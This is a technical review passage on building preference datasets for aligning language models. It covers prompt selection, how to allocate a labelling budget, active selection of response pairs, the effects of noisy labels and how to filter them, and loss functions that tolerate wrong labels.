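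They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores relative to others on the same kind of task, and added them to the original million. They call this selection Pre-PPO. They also began training with programming and mathematics, where correct answers or tests make the score harder to exploit. Together, these changes raised the overall result on their first test set by 1.1 points compared with ordinary PPO on the original prompts. This figure doesn't separate their effects.

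Reference answers make a low score easier to interpret. If a mathematics problem has a known solution and the model fails it, the problem is probably hard rather than meaningless. For open-ended tasks, the reference is only the best of several responses from the SFT model, so a low score is weaker evidence that the prompt is sound. RIP has no reference answers, so it can't distinguish a hard prompt from a bad one.

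Shen and colleagues cite work by Gao and others (2025), who found that overly difficult data hinder DPO and removed them before training. A possible reason is that the DPO gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders against their labels. If such a pair is hard because its label is wrong, or because the difference is beyond the model's ability, it keeps changing the model in ways that don't help. PPO has no fixed pairs and trains on whatever the model currently writes, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

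Choosing prompts for their apparent difficulty did not help DPO in the RIP experiments either. When Yu and colleagues kept the prompts whose chosen responses were, by one measure, harder for the model to produce, the Arena-Hard score fell from 37.9 to 32.2. Keeping prompts with many topics and intentions lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 48.4 to 46.3 and raised Arena-Hard only to 39.0.

For reasoning tasks, developers commonly remove prompts that are too easy as well as those that are too hard, as *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n attempts include at least one success and one failure is

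1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model attempts a problem eight times, the chance of getting both a correct and a wrong response to compare is 99% when it solves the problem half the time and 57% when it solves it 10% or 90% of the time. At 1% or 99%, the chance is only 8%.

Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues' filter for reasoning problems also removes some that are too hard. A model writes a problem and its answer, then tries to solve the problem several times without seeing that answer. If its most common answer differs from the original, the researchers discard the problem, since either the original answer is wrong or the problem is too difficult. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems with reinforcement learning, not preference training. Its average accuracy on mathematics and science tests was 57.2%, compared with 53.0% without the filter, even though only 2,926 of the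 5,000 problems remained.

Difficulty also changes during training. A model may solve a problem half the time at the start and 99% of the time later, when eight attempts will rarely include a failure. Developers usually filter by difficulty once, before training. Reinforce-Rej, the method proposed in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, repeats the filtering throughout training, so the selection matches the model's current ability.

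## How should a limited labelling budget be spent?

A developer with enough good prompts still has to decide which labels to pay for. With money for 10,000 comparisons, they could compare one pair of responses for each of 10,000 prompts, or ten pairs for each of 1,000. They also have to choose which responses to compare and whether to spend the whole budget. The best choice depends partly on whether the labels will be used to train a reward model or used directly in DPO.

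### More prompts, or more responses to each?

In an early test, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024, *Does RLHF Scale?*) trained reward models on solutions to up to 11,000 mathematics questions, with each solution marked correct or incorrect. They enlarged the dataset in two ways. One series used all the questions and raised the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and raised the number of questions from 1,375 to 11,000. Both series therefore grew from 55,000 solutions to 440,000. At equal dataset size, the reward models trained on more questions were better at picking a correct solution from several candidates, and their advantage was larger with 64 candidates than with 4.

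Labels on the same prompt partly repeat one another. Survey statisticians have a formula for the similar problem of interviewing several people in each household. If a developer buys N labels, with k for each prompt, they carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

labels on separate prompts, where ρ is the correlation between labels on the same prompt. If ρ is 0.2, then 55,000 labels are worth about 30,600 separate ones with 5 per prompt, but only 6,250 with 40 per prompt. The formula applies to estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide to what a model learns.

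Buying more than one label per prompt can make sense when prompts are expensive relative to labels. If a new prompt costs p and a label costs c, the best number of labels per prompt is √((p/c) · (1 − ρ)/ρ). If ρ is 0.2, a prompt costs a cent and a label costs a dollar, the formula gives 0.2, so the developer should buy one label per prompt. If a specialist instead charges $20 to write each prompt, it gives about nine.

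The experiments in *Tulu 3* also suggest that DPO benefits more from new prompts than from extra pairs on existing ones. Adding pairs with new prompts improved several benchmark scores. The researchers also enlarged UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without adding prompts, by using nearly all of the six pairs that can be formed from each prompt's four responses. The average score hardly changed, and scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and a reading test fell slightly. The extra pairs reused ratings that GPT-4 had already given, so this experiment shows that reusing old ratings adds little, but it doesn't test whether collecting new ones for the same prompts would help.

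New prompts also differ in usefulness. Prompts not used in SFT worked slightly better than prompts reused from it, and the best mixture contained both. Adding preference pairs for synthetic mathematics and programming prompts did not improve scores in those subjects and slightly lowered the average score.

More responses per prompt can still help if nobody has to label them. When Hou and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a reward model scored every response, so extra responses required more computation but no more labelling. Most of the benefit came from raising the number per prompt from 1 to 4, and going from 8 to 16 added little. On a test of general conversation, 16 responses gave a clearly worse result.

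### Choosing which two responses to label

Newer systems often generate many responses to each prompt but label only one pair. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing that pair. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families each write a response. A reward model then scores every response using a set of small networks on top of one frozen language model. The average of the networks' outputs is the predicted score, and the amount by which they differ is the estimate of how uncertain that score is.

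A selection rule then picks two of the 30 responses. A judge model rates both, and the higher-rated one becomes the chosen response. Finally, the researchers retrain the reward model on all the pairs collected so far and start the next batch.

Suppose the reward model makes these predictions for four responses:

| Response | Predicted score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
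| B | 2.0 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.2 to 2.8 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

An older rule, InfoMax, selects the most uncertain comparison. In the best case for B, it leads C by 3.3 − 0.2 = 3.1 points, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 96% chance of winning. In the worst case, B trails by 2.1 points and has an 11% chance. No other pair has such a wide spread, so InfoMax selects B and C.

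The new rules favour pairs with a wide quality gap instead. DELTAUCB selects the pair whose gap could be largest. Here that is A and D, whose gap could be as large as 3.5 − (−1.5) = 5 points. Uncertainty still affects the choice, because a wider range allows a larger gap. If B's range were 0.4 to 3.6, DELTAUCB would pair B with D.

DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) adds randomness. It draws a random plausible score for every response and selects the response with the highest score, then draws again and selects the one with the lowest. It would usually select A and D, but would sometimes include B or C.

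Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from the UltraFeedback prompts, then trained the Tülu 3 SFT model on it with DPO. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset. The table gives the gains in points over the starting model. The DPO column averages GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, and the last column is accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| How the pair was selected | Responses judged per prompt | DPO | Reward model |
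|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 4 | +3.7 | +29.5 |
| At random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling (two likely winners) | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DELTAUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing pairs at random, while the two rules that looked for a large quality gap between responses did as well as having the judge rate all 30 responses. At least half of their gain came from AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS also improved GSM8K by 5.5 points, compared with 2.4 for random pairs. Double Thompson sampling was designed to find the best response, so it often compared two strong ones, and the gap between them was too small to learn from.

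Active selection also saved more labels for DPO than for reward modelling. DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DELTAUCB gave better results than DPO on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on a full dataset built without active selection.

The last row of the table gives some reason to doubt that labels are worth buying. Pairing a large model's responses with a small model's needed no judge and gave the best DPO result, as one would expect if the quality gap between responses matters most. However, it trained a poor reward model and did much worse with SimPO or IPO, another variant, than with DPO. DRTS and DELTAUCB stayed among the best methods with all three algorithms.

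A wide gap also makes the label easy to guess. In the example, the predicted scores already imply a 98% chance that A beats D. The label for A and D therefore provides only about 0.13 bits of information, compared with 0.96 for B and C, where 1 bit is the information from a fair coin toss. So a pair can be a very good training example for DPO even though its label provides almost no new information.

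### When uncertain pairs are worth labelling

DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. In RLHF, the labels train only the reward model, so labelling an uncertain pair can correct the reward model even if the pair would not be a good training example for the policy.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. The policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the system requests a comparison of two of them. After every 64 comparisons, it updates the reward model and then the policy. Three quarters of the policy's training pairs come from the reward model's ranking, mostly pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The most efficient version uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which two responses to compare.

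With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, each on a different prompt, this version matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. The tenfold saving doesn't come from selection alone, since the system also learns continuously and includes a small change to the training signal that prevents a late collapse in performance. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, labelled the pairs and graded the final policy. The paper's prediction that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones extrapolates far beyond the 200,000 prompts in the experiment.

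Reward models also gain from labels in the areas where they make mistakes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first had people label a small set of pairs. For each pair the current reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a large unverified pool and had language models label them. They retrieved up to four if the reward model was right with 60% confidence, and only one if it was right with 90% confidence. They then retrained the reward model and repeated the process, for eight rounds in all.

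Frequent retraining of the reward model matters for such methods because its weaknesses change as it learns. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) found that its methods for selecting comparisons worked better with small batches of labels than with large ones.

### When random pairs are good enough

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO. The models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on their own responses. The selection rule first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest difference in implied reward. Win rates were about the same as with random pairs, even when models from the GPT-5 family supplied the labels, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

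This rule also selects for wide gaps, so the result seems to conflict with the success of DRTS and DELTAUCB. One likely reason is that all the candidates came from a single model. Thirty models of different sizes produce both excellent and terrible responses, while several responses from one small model may be nearly equal in quality. Another is that the implied reward may be a poor measure of the gap. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports only a weak correlation between differences in implied reward and differences in a separate reward model's scores.

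Active selection did help Oh and colleagues in one case, where training was unstable. When they trained Gemma 2B to avoid harmful answers, training on randomly chosen pairs lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score barely changed. Their study is a reason not to assume that selection helps, but it isn't evidence against selection in general, because they tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters.

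### Saving computation instead of labels

Deng and colleagues select from pairs that already have labels, which makes training cheaper but saves nothing on labelling. They take the score difference from a separate reward model and the difference in implied reward from a small model that they have trained on 2,000 random pairs. They convert each into a rough probability that the label is right, p₁ and p₂, and combine them:

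p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

A pair has to look clear by both measures to rank near the top, because two values of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.69.

They used this method to select 6,000 pairs, a tenth of UltraFeedback. After DPO on these pairs, Llama 3 8B scored 19.5 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.3 for the full dataset and 12.3 for 6,000 random pairs. The Instruct version scored 30.0, 28.6 and 22.7 respectively. The improvement over the full dataset was much larger for Mistral 7B, which scored 26.0 compared with 18.0, and very small for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

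A smaller test again shows that DPO works poorly with uncertain pairs. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. It won 91% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval when trained on pairs where the reward model scored the chosen response far above the rejected one, 83% with random pairs, and 73% with pairs whose scores were almost equal.

Even so, this approach requires responses and scores for every prompt, including those whose pairs the developer will discard. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOTA, a method that avoids this by selecting prompts before generating responses. DOTA starts with pairs for a random 3% of the prompts. It uses them to adjust a text-embedding model so that prompts likely to produce similar pairs have similar embeddings, and then sorts all the prompts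 into clusters.

DOTA then samples a few prompts from one cluster at a time, generates and labels a pair for each, and measures how much the policy prefers the wrong response:

log π(y_r | x) − log π(y_c | x).

A cluster's priority is the average of this value plus a bonus that shrinks as DOTA revisits the cluster. DOTA therefore focuses mostly on clusters where the policy disagrees with the labels, but keeps checking the others.

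Zhang and colleagues tested it on prompts from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a reward model as the judge. After three rounds, Llama 3 8B had these average scores over nine benchmarks with known answers.

| Data used in each round | Score | Computation, relative to using every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 42.4 | 100% |
| Random 30% of prompts | 39.3 | 29% |
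| Best 30% of pairs, by the method of Deng and colleagues | 41.6 | 57% |
| DOTA, 30% of prompts | 42.8 | 30% |

DOTA matched training on the full dataset with less than a third of the computation. Deng and colleagues' method did worse than the full dataset here, although it beat the full dataset on UltraFeedback. The source of the prompts may explain the difference, because the selected pairs also did slightly worse than the full set in their own small test on this Anthropic dataset.

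Variety by itself explains little of DOTA's advantage. Sampling equally from every cluster scored 39.7, hardly better than random sampling, which already covers most kinds of prompt. Always sampling from the cluster with the most disagreement scored 40.9, and balancing variety and disagreement scored 42.8.

The theory behind the measure is weaker than these results. Zhang and colleagues show that a pair's gradient is roughly proportional to the gradient of the difference in log-probabilities, but a large difference does not imply a large gradient. The measure also depends on response length. If the policy gives every token a log-probability of −0.5, a chosen response of 400 tokens totals −200 and a rejected one of 300 tokens totals −150. The measure then shows strong disagreement only because the chosen response is longer.

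### How much data is enough?

For DPO, the benefits of more data often level off early, but when they do depends on the data. The Tülu 3 researchers still saw gains from new prompts as they built datasets of 271,409 pairs for their 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for their 70-billion-parameter one. Yet Djuhera and colleagues built a set of 190,000 pairs from the best parts of several public datasets, and it beat the larger Tülu 3 set in 19 of 20 comparisons on knowledge, reasoning, common sense and instruction following.

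Training settings also affect how many pairs a model can learn from. DPO soon stops learning from a pair with a wide margin, but a smaller beta delays this. Deng and colleagues set beta to 0.01 and found that training on 3,000 selected pairs worked about as well as training on a full dataset 20 times as large.

The gains from training a policy with PPO also level off. Hou and colleagues used more than 200,000 prompts and saw rapid gains early on, then almost none, although the reward model's scores kept rising. Larger policies also gained less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks was 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter one. Better labels might therefore have helped more than additional prompts.

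Reward models can benefit from far more data if the pairs are checked. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checks by people and language models. In an experiment with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small initial training set did not improve the reward model. Performance kept rising as checked pairs were added.

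The first part of the checked data was by far the most valuable per pair. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of that early version, already outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The rest of the data still helped, and the final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the earlier open model. Few developers could afford millions of new labels, but Liu and colleagues mostly reused existing ones.

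### An example with $10,000

Suppose a developer has $10,000 and a large supply of free prompts. Generating a response costs $0.002. A comparison costs $1 if a person makes it and $0.005 if a judge model does. The table shows how many prompts each plan could cover.

| Plan for each prompt | Cost apart from labels | Prompts, human labels | Prompts, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare 2 responses once | $0.004 | 9,960 | 1,111,000 |
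| Compare 5 separate pairs | $0.02 | 1,992 | 222,000 |
| Generate 30 responses, compare 2 | $0.06 | 9,434 | 154,000 |

With human labels, the second plan covers four fifths fewer prompts and saves almost nothing, so it makes sense only if good prompts are scarce. The third plan covers only 5% fewer prompts than the first and lets the developer choose pairs with a wide gap. If the results of Melikidze and colleagues also hold for human labels, 9,434 such pairs would be more useful for DPO than several times as many random ones.

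When a judge model does the labelling, generating 30 responses costs twelve times as much as the label, and the third plan covers 86% fewer prompts than the first. But few developers have a million varied prompts. For 50,000 prompts, random pairs would cost $450 and selected pairs $3,250, so the developer could afford either. If computation is the main constraint, choosing the prompts first, as DOTA does, saves more of it than choosing among finished responses. Pairing responses from a large model and a small one would cost only about $200, but the model being trained could then pick up habits or unwanted traits that distinguish the two.

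For a reward model, the developer should include more pairs that are hard for the current model to judge, and retrain often. Human labelling makes frequent retraining difficult. A six-week contract with weekly deliveries allows about six rounds of about 1,600 comparisons each, while Asghari and colleagues' system would update about 150 times on the same total number of labels.

The developer could also train on 2,500 pairs, then 5,000, and compare the results before spending the rest of the budget. Under the assumptions of Aouad and colleagues' formula, increasing the comparisons from 5,000 to 10,000 raises the highest achievable reward by less than 4%. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in their DPO average as noise. If doubling the data gains less than that, more labels of the same kind are probably not worth buying.

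The remaining money might go into more careful labels instead. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 and compared three ways of having people check the pairs they added. The average rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good response to each prompt should contain, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools.

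## How much do wrong labels cost, and can they be filtered out?

Some wrong labels are accidental, and others come from a judge's bias, such as favoring long answers. Accidental errors partly cancel out over many pairs but biased ones do not, so two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can have very different effects on the trained model.

### Random errors

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and random errors reverse 20% of the labels. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% preference implies a reward difference of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and 74% implies log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. A reward model fitted to these labels would learn less than half of the true reward difference, but it would still rank A above B.

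More generally, if people prefer A with probability p and accidents reverse a share ε of the labels, A wins with frequency

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

The order therefore stays the same at any error rate below 50%, but reward differences shrink, especially for strong preferences. With 20% of labels reversed, no response can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so no reward difference can appear larger than log 4 = 1.39. A 99% preference keeps only 29% of its true reward difference, while a 60% preference keeps about 60%. Random errors thus make it harder to tell important preferences from trivial ones.

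Wrong labels also make the data less informative. For a close pair, the number of labels needed to find the right order grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. An error rate of 20% requires 2.8 times as many labels as with no errors, 30% requires 6 times as many, and 40% requires 25 times as many.

Experiments also show the harm from wrong labels accelerating as the error rate rises. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) took correct labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model, added errors at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summaries and dialogue. Below an error rate of 30%, each 10-point increase in errors lowered the win rate against the SFT model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training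 still helped slightly at an error rate of 45% but did harm at 50%.

Later experiments found losses of a similar size. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), reversing 30% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate on GSM8K from 58.7% to 42.1%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. With 30% of the labels reversed, the model won 34.5% of comparisons against the same model trained on the original labels. But the original labels also contain errors. If 25% of them were already wrong, reversing a random 30% would raise the share of wrong labels to 40%, where the losses become steep.

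Estimates of the error rate in real data vary. Gao and colleagues collect published figures of 19–37% for crowd workers and 21–37% for reward models, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5–20% for most human labelling. These figures depend on whose judgement counts as correct, and some of the "errors" are differences of opinion.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose that a judge mislabels 20 of every 100 pairs, and that all 20 errors fall among the 30 pairs where the shorter response is better. Two thirds of the labels in those 30 pairs are then wrong. A model trained on them will learn to favor the longer response even where it is worse, and more labels from the same judge will only strengthen that preference.

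Song describes three common biases in judge models, which tend to favour responses from their own model family, longer responses, and whichever response comes first. The proposed remedies are to use a judge from a different family, adjust for length, and show each pair in both orders.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with. If a developer randomises the order of the two responses, position is unrelated to quality, so the bias produces only random errors. Randomisation can't fix length or style bias, because length and style are properties of the responses themselves. Combining several judges helps if their biases differ, but judges that all favour longer responses will produce the same wrong labels.

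Gao and colleagues found that the type of noise made little difference at a given error rate. They tested random reversals, errors concentrated in close pairs, and random errors in the reward scores, but not biases that favour a particular feature of the responses.

Luo and colleagues did test such a bias, in a simulation where the true reward was a weighted sum of features. A model's error is its angle from the true direction, as in the proof about two weak teachers. The angle was about 9° with correct labels. Across label error rates from 10% to 40%, it averaged 22° when the label errors were random and 34° when they depended on an irrelevant feature.

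### Five datasets under the same training

The errors in real datasets are not marked, so researchers need another judge to find them. Djuhera and colleagues used a separate reward model, FsfairX, to check five public preference datasets. They trained two SFT models on each dataset with the same settings, then repeated the training using only the pairs in which FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and programming.

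| Dataset | Approximate size | Llama 3.1 8B, all pairs | Llama, confirmed pairs | Qwen 2.5 7B, all pairs | Qwen, confirmed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 50.1 | | 56.6 | |
| Tülu 3 | 273,000 | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO mix | 44,000 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,000 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
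| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

The Tülu 3 data gave the best average for both models. Part of this lead may come from size, since the Tülu 3 data contain more pairs than the other four datasets combined. The training settings may also have helped, because they came from the Tülu 3 project, where developers had tuned them for similar data.

FsfairX scored the chosen response above the rejected one in only 70–80% of the pairs in the four general datasets. The code dataset had fewer conflicts between scores and labels, probably because its makers created many of the rejected responses by inserting bugs into working code. Removing the conflicting pairs raised the average in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. But the filter also widens the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, which could explain some of the improvement.

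The researchers then built UltraMix from all five datasets. They kept a pair if its prompt was rated "good" or "excellent", its difficulty was above "very easy", and the reward model ranked its two responses in the same order as the label. The chosen response also had to score above the 25th percentile of its dataset, or above the 80th for the code dataset, which would otherwise have supplied too many programming tasks. After removing duplicate prompts, they had about 170,000 pairs. They then added 17,000 more on mathematics and programming, and 3,000 requests for information and reasoning problems whose prompts were only average.

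UltraMix is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 dataset and gave better averages, 56.0 for Llama and 62.1 for Qwen. It also gave the best average for six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. But 81% of UltraMix comes from the Tülu 3 data, and just removing the unconfirmed pairs from those data gave about two fifths of the improvement. The first version of UltraMix, with 170,000 pairs, gave averages of 54.2 for Llama and 60.5 for Qwen, no better than the filtered Tülu 3 data. The rest of the gain therefore came with the last 20,000 pairs, which restored the balance of tasks.

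Djuhera and colleagues also tested parts of the recipe separately.

| Pairs used for training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, order confirmed | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Mixture, good prompts | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Mixture, good prompts and balanced tasks | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| Full UltraMix recipe | 56.0 | 62.1 |
| Tülu 3, all pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |

Keeping only pairs whose order was confirmed improved every dataset on its own, but the filtered mixture did worse than the unfiltered Tülu 3 data. Most likely, the mixture contained too many pairs from the weaker datasets, and checking labels did not correct that. The experiment doesn't show whether the filter helped the mixture, because there is no score for the unfiltered version.

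### Can a reward model check the labels?

If a reward model disagrees with a quarter of the labels, it would be a mistake to conclude that a quarter of the labels are wrong, because the reward model also makes errors. Let a be the error rate of the labels and b that of the reward model. If their errors are unrelated, they agree with frequency

(1 − a)(1 − b) + ab.

An agreement of 75% is then compatible with very different amounts of label noise.

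| Reward model's error rate | Labels' error rate | Errors left after removing disputed pairs | Errors after reversing disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 8% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Removing disputed pairs leaves a cleaner dataset whenever there are errors to remove, although in the last two rows most of the discarded labels were correct. Reversing the disputed labels is riskier, because every label then matches the reward model's prediction. In the second row, this would more than double the number of errors.

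The calculation fails if the labels and the reward model share a bias. Suppose 5 of every 100 labels are wrong because they favour the longer response, and the reward model has the same bias. The filter keeps all five, and if it removes 25 other pairs, the wrong labels rise from 5% to 6.7% of the dataset. Filtering can thus reduce random errors while increasing the share of labels that are wrong because of a shared bias.

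FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback, which also supplied many of the Tülu 3 prompts, so FsfairX is not fully independent of the data it was used to check. Djuhera and colleagues found a similar distribution of score differences on two of the datasets with another reward model, Skywork. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to FsfairX, but the two reward models could still share a bias.

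### Removing pairs or reversing labels

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. For each version, they trained Llama 3 8B with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO. These are the average scores that a reward model not used for cleaning gave the trained models' responses:

| Pairs treated as unreliable | Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
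|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with the label | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with the label | Reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of six reward models disagree | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models disagree | Reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models disagree | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

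Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Reversing their labels instead did worse each time, as expected from the calculation above if the reward models make many mistakes.

Yeh and Li found another reason when they read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had rejected. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Neither order is right for such a pair, so reversing the label doesn't help. Voting also handles pairs in which both responses are harmful better than a single judge does. A single judge has to choose one and agrees with the label about half the time, whereas six reward models tend to split their votes, which makes the pair more likely to be removed.

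Some of the benefit may have little to do with labels. One method ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 prompts that touched on the most topics and intentions. When GPT-4o judged the resulting models against models trained on the full data, this method did slightly better than the majority vote on two of the four datasets. The comparisons covered only 200 prompts and counted ties in favour of the cleaned data, so small differences are weak evidence.

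The last row of the table is also hard to explain. Removing only the labels that all six reward models rejected cut the average reward on PKU-SafeRLHF almost in half, although it should be the safest treatment. Yeh and Li had no verified labels, so they could not check how many of the removed labels were wrong. They put the best removal rate at 20–30%, but their results only partly support this, since filtering by reward gap lowered the average reward on UltraFeedback at every removal rate from 10% to 40%.

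### Should close pairs be dropped?

Another approach is to remove pairs whose responses have similar scores, without judging whether each label is right. Gao and colleagues found that this helped when errors were concentrated in close pairs, even when the filter discarded more than half of the data. It did not help when labels were reversed purely at random, because those errors are as common in clear pairs as in close ones. Very strict filtering was harmful because too few pairs remained. The test favoured the filter, because the filter used the same reward model that had supplied the correct labels.

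Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue that reward models should learn from pairs with large differences of similar size. Training treats a pair's single label as certain. If people prefer the chosen response with probability p, this assigns a weight of 1 where p would be correct. In their derivation, the average squared error in the loss is proportional to

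Var(p) + (1 − E[p])²,

where E[p] is the average of p and Var(p) is its variance. If two pairs both have p = 0.9, this equals 0.010. If one has p = 0.99 and the other 0.81, the average is still 0.9, but the error rises to about 0.018. So at the same average strength, consistent preferences are better than varied ones.

The derivation treats p as unrelated to the difference in reward, even though the Bradley-Terry formula makes p depend on that difference. For an exact tie, the loss is the same whichever response the label favours, so the error is zero. If the reward model is accurate, the error peaks at a reward difference of about 1.3 and then declines. This supports using pairs with large differences but does not imply that the closest pairs are the worst.

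Lin and colleagues tested whether reward differences indicate reliable labels by having GPT-4 judge each of 512 pairs from Anthropic's dataset 12 times. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for more than half, and it agreed with the original labels 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest differences, it gave the same answer every time for fewer than 40% of pairs and agreed with the labels less than half the time.

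They report that filtering out pairs with small differences improved both RLHF and DPO. One of their measures, "calibrated accuracy", is less convincing because it is the reward model's prediction of its own accuracy. Training on pairs with large differences could make a reward model more confident without making it more accurate. The filter also ignores the direction of the difference, so it keeps a wrongly labeled pair if the difference is large.

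This advice seems to conflict with the finding that labelling uncertain pairs can improve a reward model. The two may differ because models supplied most of the labels in those experiments, and models may judge close pairs more consistently than people do. With human labels, a close pair needs many judgements. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a preference rate to within 10 percentage points takes 35 labels if the true rate is 90% and 97 if it is 50%.

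### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Developers can also keep all the pairs and change the loss. Let L be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled, L′ the loss with the label reversed, and ε the assumed error rate. Conservative DPO (cDPO) minimises

(1 − ε)L + εL′.

This keeps the model's predictions from becoming too certain. If ε is 0.2, the loss is smallest when the predicted chance that the chosen response wins is 80%, and increasing the margin beyond that point raises the loss.

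Robust DPO (rDPO) tries to cancel the effect of the errors. Its loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives it, is

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

At an error rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33L − 0.33L′. When this loss is averaged over correct and reversed labels, the L′ terms cancel and leave the loss that correct labels would have given. But the developer has to know the error rate, and the correction becomes unstable as that rate approaches 50%. At 45%, the corrected loss is 5.5L − 4.5L′, so chance errors in a finite dataset have a much larger effect.

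Both methods treat every pair alike. Newer methods use the policy's margins to decide which labels to trust. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each pair's margin with the recent average. A high margin suggests a correct label, a low one suggests a reversed label, and one near the average may indicate a tie. The method mixes three losses based on this comparison, one of which discourages a large margin in either direction. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the margins are uninformative until the policy has learned something.

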